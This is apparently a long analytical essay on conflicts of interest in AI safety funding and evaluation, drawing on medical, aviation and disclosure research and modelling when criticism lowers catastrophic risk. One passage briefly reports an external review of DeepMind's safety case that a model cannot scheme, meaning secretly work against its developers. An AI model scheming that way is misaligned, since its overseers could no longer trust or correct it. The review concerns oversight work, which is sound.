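Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish both. Its *Funders* page now names the companies it works with and lists two more projects with OpenAI in 2026. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for company work, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a financial interest in the AI progress it measures.

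The criticism improved Epoch's practices and doesn't seem to have cost it its largest donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $8.5 million that April.

### Taking shares in the company

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In a public explanation, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said he was unsure the move was right. He thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

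Carlsmith acknowledged that a salary and shares from Anthropic could make him reluctant to push for anything that hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing its shares lose value. He already owned other shares that tended to rise with the AI industry. He had also agreed that Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but that he could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

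A reader asked Carlsmith why he would take shares, since someone who evaluates Claude's character should not lose a fortune by finding Claude unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. If Anthropic ever had to decide whether to drop out of the AI race, employees who owned shares could lose a lot of money by choosing safety. But he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, freedom in his career, helping his family and perhaps having children. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep thinking about whether to give them up.

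A colleague at Anthropic thought his shares in the company hardly affected his decisions. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and said he never noticed their value influencing him when he argued for something that would cost the company money. He expected his friends and workplace to bias him far more. Another reader replied that this was weak evidence, because people often don't notice what influences them. The colleague accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

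Replies on the EA Forum to Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* were divided. Greg Colbourn thought it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" to take the job. Richard Chappell, who said he had no personal stake, thought Carlsmith simply judged the arguments differently. Caleb Parikh felt good about the move because Carlsmith seemed unusually thoughtful and earnest.

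Carlsmith's candour helps readers decide how much to trust his later views on Anthropic, and they can compare those views with his earlier writing. But his candour doesn't reduce his stake. Anthropic could reduce such stakes by paying people who make safety decisions cash of equal value instead of shares, although they would still depend on their salaries. Carlsmith considered this option too. He worried that expecting safety staff to give up their shares for nothing would give talented researchers a reason to take jobs making the models more powerful.

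Divestment also reduces conflicts of interest less for some people than for others. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, partly to end confusion about his role in its grants. When asked whether his family would sell its Anthropic shares, he replied that his wife had no current plan to sell all of hers. The decision was hers, and the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would make little difference, because he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to the company's president. This seems right. Giving up his part in grantmaking reduced the conflict more, though he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board at the time.

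### Rules for critics

Critics can follow similar rules by checking their facts with the people they criticise and stating their own interests.

Organisations in the field already share drafts with each other. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about the 2017 grant, and the Long-Term Future Fund showed its write-ups to grantees before publishing them. Carlsmith showed his post to both his employers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR released.

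In all these cases the writer was on fairly good terms with the subject. A grantee who sends a hostile draft to a funder tells the funder who is about to criticise it and gives it time to apply pressure. Such a critic could send only the factual claims, through someone else if necessary, and set a firm deadline. The subject should be able to correct mistakes but not veto the conclusions.

Checking a single fact can help even when the main complaint is right. Meemi correctly reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, but also had "slight evidence" that no agreement stopped OpenAI from training on it. There was a verbal agreement, and asking Epoch might have revealed it. Meemi limited the damage by marking which claims were second-hand and which were guesses.

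Kaufman's three-sentence disclosure is a good example of how to state an interest. He said that his wife sat on GiveWell's board and worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, both of which his post discussed, and that his own employer had received money from Open Philanthropy. He also said he hadn't shown her the post and didn't know her views. Transformer put its disclosure about Coefficient Giving in brackets right after naming the funder, where readers were most likely to need it.

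Critics should disclose interests that could bias them against their subject as well as those that could bias them in its favour. Habryka's draft listed past quarrels, competing projects and opposing political goals for grantmakers to consider, and the same list would apply to someone who writes about a funder. A critic should mention a rejected grant application, a job at a rival company or an old dispute with the person concerned.

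Anonymous critics can't fully disclose their conflicts of interest without revealing who they are. They can still say that they once applied for a grant or that they work for a competitor, but readers can't confirm it.

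## What medicine, aviation and experiments show

Most of the evidence about conflicts of interest in AI safety is testimony or single cases. Nobody has tested whether Apollo's ban on separate grants or Carlsmith's openness about his shares leads to better judgements. Researchers in other fields have measured how much company money shifts findings, and have tested whether disclosure protects the people who hear it and whether people report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment.

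### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has the best evidence on funding, because thousands of trials ask much the same question (does this treatment work?) and say who paid. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* gives the main results:

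- Company-sponsored trials found that the product worked 1.27 times as often as other trials did (95% confidence interval: 1.17 to 1.37).
- Their overall conclusions favoured the product 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).
- Their conclusions matched their own results less often (0.83 times as often, 0.70 to 0.98).

So if 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 company trials would.

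The usual checks on a trial's quality didn't explain the gap. Company trials assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other trials, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient was getting. The gap may arise because companies choose weak rival drugs for comparison or, more innocently, because they mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work. Lundh and colleagues couldn't fully separate these explanations, and they rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

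Trial results are slightly less favourable to the sponsor when industry shares the funding with others. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because heavily cited trials tend to be successful ones.

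In AI safety, the closest match to a company-sponsored drug trial is a company's own safety report. Apollo's paid evaluations are a looser match, and METR is looser still, because it takes no company money and is linked to Anthropic's share price through donors. Nobody could calculate a figure like 1.27 for AI safety today, because there are few evaluations, they test different things, and no later outcome shows which ones were right.

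### Company money in AI research

Recent studies have measured company funding of AI research, but they don't show whether it changes findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers from 1998, 11% of those from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no declared funding. That could be because companies pick strong researchers and give them more computing power.

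Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The field's main association didn't require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, so Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form. In medicine, by contrast, the reporting guideline described in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks authors to list their conflicts and anything they did to limit the effects.

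Company money might also affect which questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use, but the universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%. Someone who worries mainly about extinction might be glad that companies study alignment, so this pattern is weak evidence of a harmful bias.

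The most detailed study of company ties covers social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They found that:

- 49% of the articles had a tie recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules to cover, but readers could find a tie in only 20% of them.
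- Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.
- About a third of the articles with an academic editor had one with ties to these companies, and none of the articles disclosed this.
- Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work.

These figures are probably too low. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the money had changed anyone's interests or had gone to people who already had those interests.

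In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose views happen to suit it and then leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more, get promoted and train students. A field can therefore become biased even if every researcher in it is honest, which is close to what the "Moloch" essay predicts for AI safety. Accusing individual grantees of corruption would then be unfair and useless, and it would be better to fund people with different views.

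### Why warned listeners did worse

Disclosure is supposed to let listeners correct for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that it can do the opposite. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06, and worked like this:

1. Each student was either an adviser or an estimator throughout.
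2. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew that its value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
3. Each estimator read one adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.
4. The estimator guessed the value and could earn up to $5 for being accurate.
5. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50.
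6. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
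| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Estimators who saw the warning trusted the advice less. The gap between the advice and their guesses grew by about $2.50, but the advice rose by $4.00, so they didn't discount it enough. Their errors clearly grew, though the fall in their earnings was only borderline significant.

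Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Disclosure changed the advice in this experiment. The earlier Bayesian example assumed that it would not, which is why knowing about a conflict could only help the listener there.

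People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated facts such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Their estimates shifted towards the suggestion, and telling them that it came from someone trying to mislead them made no significant difference.

In the coin experiment, students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four real houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and everyone learned some of the true prices along the way. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 when nobody disclosed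 this incentive, and about $255,000 when they had to disclose it themselves. Dealing with the same person repeatedly didn't stop the exaggeration, although working relationships in AI safety can last much longer than four rounds.

Unlike the students, a researcher who misleads colleagues for years has a reputation to lose. Readers of a safety report can also compare it with other reports. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn against assuming that these differences will make disclosure work. They argue that in the experiments where disclosure helped, it was often unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. In AI safety the bias is more likely to be unconscious, and readers won't know how much to adjust for it.

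### Following advice you don't trust

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes an experiment in Pittsburgh in which 240 people took part in pairs. One person in each pair chose between two dice games with different prizes, and the other gave advice. Almost everyone in an earlier test had preferred game A, but some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked game B.

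When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when they disclosed it. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down. They seem to have taken "I get a prize if you choose B" as a request for a favour.

People may also worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this worry whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small. It was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In the dice experiments, the pressure to comply also fell when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later.

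This matters for grantmaking in a small field. Suppose Felix tells his colleagues at the fund that Marta is his housemate and then argues for her grant. They may find it awkward to vote against her in front of him. The fund could have an administrator announce the tie and let members vote privately, which would take little time. The problem is smaller for published disclosures, because a stranger reading METR's report doesn't have to face anyone at METR.

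Disclosure can also mislead by increasing trust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes cases in which this happens because the tie sounds like a sign of expertise. For example, "former Anthropic researcher" discloses a possible conflict of interest, but it is also a good reason to think that someone knows how Anthropic trains its models.

### When advisers can turn the conflict down

In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse them. Advisers saw a large grid of dots and knew how many were filled in. Each advised a partner who could see only a small corner of the grid and would earn $5 for guessing within ten dots of the correct number.

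In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, all the advisers earned more if their partner guessed too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse, raising its average overestimate from 29 dots to 92.

The second experiment, with 101 pairs, let advisers choose between earning $5 if their partner was accurate and $10 if their partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would know their choice, 63% took the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, 33% did. Partners were accurate 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it.

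A third experiment, with 248 pairs, let some advisers choose whether to disclose as well as whether to accept the conflict. The share who accepted it was 39% with no disclosure, 16% with compulsory disclosure and 24% with voluntary disclosure. Every adviser who turned down the conflict and could choose whether to disclose told their partner they had turned it down. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure helped partners about equally. However, partners were told when an adviser had chosen to say nothing, whereas readers of AI safety research often won't notice a missing disclosure.

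These results suggest that the way to handle a tie depends on whether the person can avoid it. Karnofsky can't reasonably avoid being married to Anthropic's president, so disclosing the marriage won't remove the conflict, and recusal matters more. An evaluator can refuse a gift and a researcher can turn down shares, so requiring disclosure might lead some of them to decline. But the advisers in the experiment gave up only a few dollars, and someone offered millions in Anthropic shares might prefer to take them and disclose it.

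### Are readers fair to honest recipients?

Readers may also discount good work because of who paid for it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 of 503 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's medical research agency), or not at all.

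The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were still about half as high (odds ratio 0.52) when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The reduction was similar for rigorous and weak trials.

Some discount is reasonable, because Lundh and colleagues found a bias that the usual quality checks don't catch. But the doctors couldn't know whether half was the right amount, and they discounted an honest company scientist's excellent trial as much as a careless one's. Rigour still mattered more than funding. A highly rigorous trial had about three times the odds of a middling one, so by a rough calculation (3.07 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6) an excellent company trial would still have better odds than a middling government one.

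An AI safety researcher funded by Anthropic can therefore expect some unfair suspicion, and can partly overcome it with work that others can check. This is harder than in medicine, where doctors broadly agree on what makes a trial rigorous. AI safety researchers have no such agreement about evaluations, so readers may judge the work more by who funded it.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

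Aviation offers a way to learn about errors without publicly blaming anyone. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts can call them for details, then remove their names and add the report to a public database.

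People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot reported the event within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system has received more than two million reports and has used them to warn airlines and airports about hazards. The number of crashes it has prevented is much harder to show, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the decades in which flying became far safer. Reports are also voluntary, so counting them can't measure how common an error is.

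Denmark provides better evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet. In 2001 it passed a law that kept reports of aviation mistakes confidential and protected staff who reported their own. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase that large surely means that controllers were reporting more of their mistakes. Some of it may have come from greater awareness of reporting rather than less fear.

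Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly where the recorded rates were high. The better-led teams were probably reporting a larger share of their errors rather than making more. Eight units is a very small sample, but the study gives a reason not to judge an organisation by how many problems it admits to. If critics punish the AI company that publishes the most incidents, other companies have an incentive to publish fewer.

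Google DeepMind let outsiders examine its argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers reported "important gaps and shortcomings", but feared that publishing criticism might discourage developers from sharing such arguments in future. They gave no evidence that it had. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests using confidentiality agreements and letting companies correct factual errors and publish a response, but accepts that companies must still risk some embarrassment.

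Confidential reporting would suit accidental errors in AI safety better than conflicts of interest. An engineer who accidentally gives a model too much access is much like a pilot who misreads an altitude. A funder's conflict of interest is an ongoing situation, and the person who has it may not think anything has gone wrong. It is also harder to hide who a report is about. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but a report about a grantmaker who is dating the head of a London evaluator might describe only one person.

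Aviation does not rely on confidentiality alone. When a plane crashes, public investigators publish their findings, and airlines can't refuse them access. AI evaluators have much less power. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they depend on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies. A private complaints channel with no investigator could end up like FTX's, where complaints went to people who had reasons to suppress them.

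AI safety would also need an independent body to receive reports, as NASA does for aviation. The EA movement's Community Health team takes complaints in confidence, but some complaints might concern the organisation it belongs to. If a new body relied on funding from Coefficient Giving or Anthropic's donors, people might distrust it as pilots distrusted the FAA. A government agency or a university could run the reporting system with separate money, publish reports without names, and pass anything criminal to the authorities.

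## When silence would raise or lower catastrophic risk

A simple condition applies Elmore's test, whether criticism does more good than harm, to catastrophic risk. Suppose someone suspects that a conflict of interest has distorted an organisation's decisions. On average, speaking up lowers catastrophic risk if:

p × c × H > M + (1 − p) × F

The left side is the risk that speaking removes, and the right side is the risk it adds. H, M and F are in percentage points, so H = 1 means correcting the distortion would cut the chance of catastrophe from, say, 10% to 9%.

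| | Dominant funder | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| p: chance that the concern marks a real distortion | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c: chance that airing it corrects the distortion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H: risk that the correction removes | 1 | 0.01 |
| M: cost of speaking in any case, such as lost time | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| F: extra cost if the concern is false, such as a good researcher leaving | 0.005 | 0.001 |
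| Risk removed on average | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Risk added on average | 0.006 | 0.0013 |

In this example, criticising the funder removes about three times as much risk as it adds, while criticising the small project adds more than six times as much risk as it removes.

In this invented example, what matters most is how the harm from a mistake compares with the harm from criticising it. The funder's mistake is 100 times as harmful as the small project's, but criticising the funder does less than five times as much harm on average. A critic would therefore need to be only about 7% sure of being right to speak out about the funder, compared with 75% for the small project.

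The result for the funder is less secure than it looks. It reverses if criticism has less than a 3% chance of changing anything, and the forum reader who said that such posts almost never drew a response from anyone powerful might put the chance lower than that. It also reverses if correcting the distortion would remove less than 0.3 percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks Coefficient Giving's grants barely affect the chance of extinction should also doubt that criticising those grants affects it much.

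Criticism could also do more harm. If it made a funder stop publishing its grants, M might be many times larger. M would have to be eight times larger to reverse the result.

A critic can reduce F by reporting only the tie itself, without claiming that it changed a decision.

The critic's standing also matters. In a comment on Elmore's post, the forum user ethai noted that high-status critics could easily shut down small or new projects but had less effect on established ones. Ethai wouldn't name examples, because those critics had more influence and naming them could backfire.

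### What people can learn from silence

The arithmetic above covers a single decision to speak. If people regularly stay silent, outsiders also lose a way of telling good organisations from bad ones.

Suppose 20 out of 100 organisations have a serious problem, and nobody criticises a sound one. If critics feel free to speak, they expose 16 of the 20 flawed organisations. That leaves 84 organisations that nobody has criticised, four of which are flawed. An outsider who has heard nothing bad about an organisation can therefore put the chance of a serious problem at about 5%.

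If 20 of 100 organisations are flawed and critics are afraid, they might expose only four of the 20. Of the 96 that nobody has criticised, 16 are flawed, or about 17%. Silence about an organisation is then little reassurance, because the chance of a problem was only slightly higher, at 20%, before taking the silence into account.

Fear therefore also harms the 80 sound organisations, because outsiders have less reason to trust them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Run Posts By Orgs*, a commenter speaking for Lightcone similarly wrote that people can be confident in their picture of an organisation only if they believe they would have heard any bad news about it. Public criticism of two other organisations had shown the commenter both the extent and the limits of their problems.

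Real critics do raise false alarms, which can make insiders' fear more damaging. Suppose outsiders with little to lose wrongly criticise eight of the 80 sound organisations, whether or not insiders are afraid. Then 16 of the 24 criticised organisations have a serious problem when insiders speak freely, but only four of 12 do when insiders are afraid. In the second case, readers would be right to take criticism less seriously, which would give well-informed insiders even less reason to risk speaking.

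### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who has good reason to speak should still hesitate if other people know the same facts and have kept quiet. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). This can happen even if everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody is biased.

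One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, but it took only one who thought it would do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action is good. The chance that at least one of N people acts is:

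1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

That probability is about 58% for five people and 82% for ten. So if ten people know a damaging story about an evaluator, and publishing it would do more harm than good, someone will probably publish it anyway.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information before anyone acts, holding a vote, imagining how a vote would go, and demanding a larger benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a person should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could.

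There is a good case for consulting others before publishing, especially when the information can't be taken back, such as a way to get past a model's safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. A critic can usually say that a company's safeguards are weak without explaining how to defeat them.

### When others are silent out of fear

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker reason to stay silent about conflicts of interest, because the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. If nine colleagues kept quiet because they thought publication would do harm, their silence is evidence against publishing, but it is very little evidence either way if they kept quiet to get another grant. A critic should try to find out why they kept quiet, perhaps by asking people who no longer depend on the funder.

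Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of those with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, but the public might have voted for it. The people who know most about a funder's personal ties are often its staff, friends and grantees, so a vote among them could also differ from the public's.

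*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that loyalty, the urge to conform and the threat of losing money or promotion already hold people back from acting alone, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. But, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people remember successful rebels better than those who did harm, so such examples prove little. One commenter on the post suggested a compromise in which people think independently but act jointly with others.

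The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If publishing a critique has a true value of +1 and each of five people can veto it, the same model gives a 58% chance that at least one will. Requiring a critic to satisfy every colleague, funder and subject would therefore block too many useful critiques. Cremer and Kemp's paper on existential risk went to about 20 reviewers, and could easily have stayed unpublished if each had held a veto.

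Society already has ways to limit some mistakes. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thought the unilateralist's curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI involved all three.

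Other people can reply to a mistaken forum post and correct it, though this can be slow and painful, as it was in the Nonlinear case. People may not get the chance to correct the release of a dangerous AI system.

### Builders and funders act alone too

If five companies could release the same dangerous system, the least worried one will probably release it first. The unilateralist's curse is therefore at least as strong a reason for AI companies to hold back a release as for their critics to stay silent.

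Competition makes this worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to build AI that can do any mental work humans can. Each compares going first with going second. If the AI goes wrong, both developers suffer the same damage, D, whoever released it. D therefore cancels out of the comparison, and a larger D gives neither developer more reason to wait. Someone who cared about both developers would count the damage as 2D and wait longer.

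Unlike the curse, this mechanism doesn't require developers to misjudge the danger, because the developers in Tan's model act out of self-interest. The result also depends on the winner taking almost everything. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, restraint can last if the expected damage is greater than the advantage of going first.

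If Tan is right, critics would achieve little by persuading companies that AI is more dangerous than they thought. They could achieve more by persuading governments to make developers liable for unsafe releases, or by persuading developers to share the winnings. These are the two remedies Tan proposes.

*Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (NunoSempere, 2024) accuses EA's leaders of invoking the unilateralist's curse selectively. He wrote that when he wanted to try something risky, he was supposed to worry about the curse and build consensus, but he doubted that Open Philanthropy held itself to the same standard when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

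Eric Neyman replied that the curse didn't apply to that grant. He imagined 1,000 thoughtful people who each have a button that would wipe out all mosquitoes. Anyone thinking of pressing it should ask why the other 999 haven't. If only one person has a button, there is nobody else's restraint to learn from. Neyman argued that Moskovitz was close to that position in 2017, because he was one of very few billionaires, perhaps the only one, who approached philanthropy as an effective altruist.

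Neyman seems right about the definition, but his reply doesn't show that the grant needed less scrutiny. A lone funder can still be wrong or have a conflict of interest, and because they can't learn this from other funders' hesitation, outside criticism is one of the few ways they could find out.

### Warning an organisation first

Critics can also choose whether to speak publicly or privately. Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, asked effective altruists to show organisations a critical draft about a week before publishing it. The critic wouldn't have to change anything, but the organisation could prepare a reply to post at the same time, without its staff having to drop everything or work through a weekend.

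Kaufman's main concern was that many readers never see a late reply. In the LessWrong discussion, he cited a post asking why Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had given $1.6 million to a consulting firm. He thought it read like the exposure of a corrupt grant, and that many people would have reached the wrong conclusion if Founders Pledge hadn't answered quickly. Another user thought it read like a rather boring search for information, so even a critic who accuses nobody can leave some readers with a false impression.

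The commenter from Lightcone objected that many critics are afraid of the organisation they are criticising, and afraid to admit it. A former FTX employee, for example, might have said nothing rather than tell the company about a critical post in advance. The commenter guessed that a duty to consult would have made two valuable critiques about 40% more likely to be abandoned or delayed by another year. Kaufman then added an exception for critics who expect retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation.

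In the funder example, publishing without warning lowers risk by 0.014 percentage points on average. Suppose that showing the funder a draft halves F because it catches errors. The benefit rises to 0.016 points if the critic always goes on to publish, but if 40% of critics give up, the average benefit falls to just under 0.01. Without the exception, a rule that critics must show funders their drafts would therefore do more harm than good. Critics who aren't afraid should still usually send the draft.

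Sarah Levin, another forum user, thought organisations had to earn this courtesy. She would write to GiveWell before criticising it, because it had answered earlier critics in technical depth and given some of them large cash prizes. She wouldn't write to the Centre for Effective Altruism because, she said, it had once broken a confidentiality request to prepare its defence against a forthcoming post. She thought the advice suited Kaufman, who knew many of EA's leaders and was married to one, but that newcomers wouldn't know which organisations to trust.

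### Keeping criticism private

Some criticism never needs to become public. A small project's leader may listen more readily to a friendly email than to a public attack, and the email takes less time to answer. Suppose the email raises the chance of a correction to 30% and cuts both M and F to 0.0001. It would then remove 0.0006 percentage points of risk and add about 0.0002, so it would be worth sending even though the public post was not.

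Private criticism is less dependable when the subject is powerful. Executives confronted Bankman-Fried privately in 2018, and he stayed in charge. Redwood kept expanding after private warnings from its main funder's staff. A private complaint works better if the critic could realistically publish it later, because the organisation then has a reason to deal with it. Someone who depends on the organisation for a job or a grant often can't threaten to publish.

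Private criticism also doesn't help outsiders decide which organisations to trust, because they can't tell whether an organisation has fixed a problem, ignored it or never had it.

A confidential channel can help people who are too frightened to write to the organisation or to publish, if the people running it can investigate and are independent, as in aviation.

The channel could publish how many complaints it received each year, how many it upheld and how many led to changes, without naming anyone. Outsiders wouldn't know which organisations had problems, but over several years they could estimate how often complaints were justified (p in the condition above) and how often they led to a correction (c).
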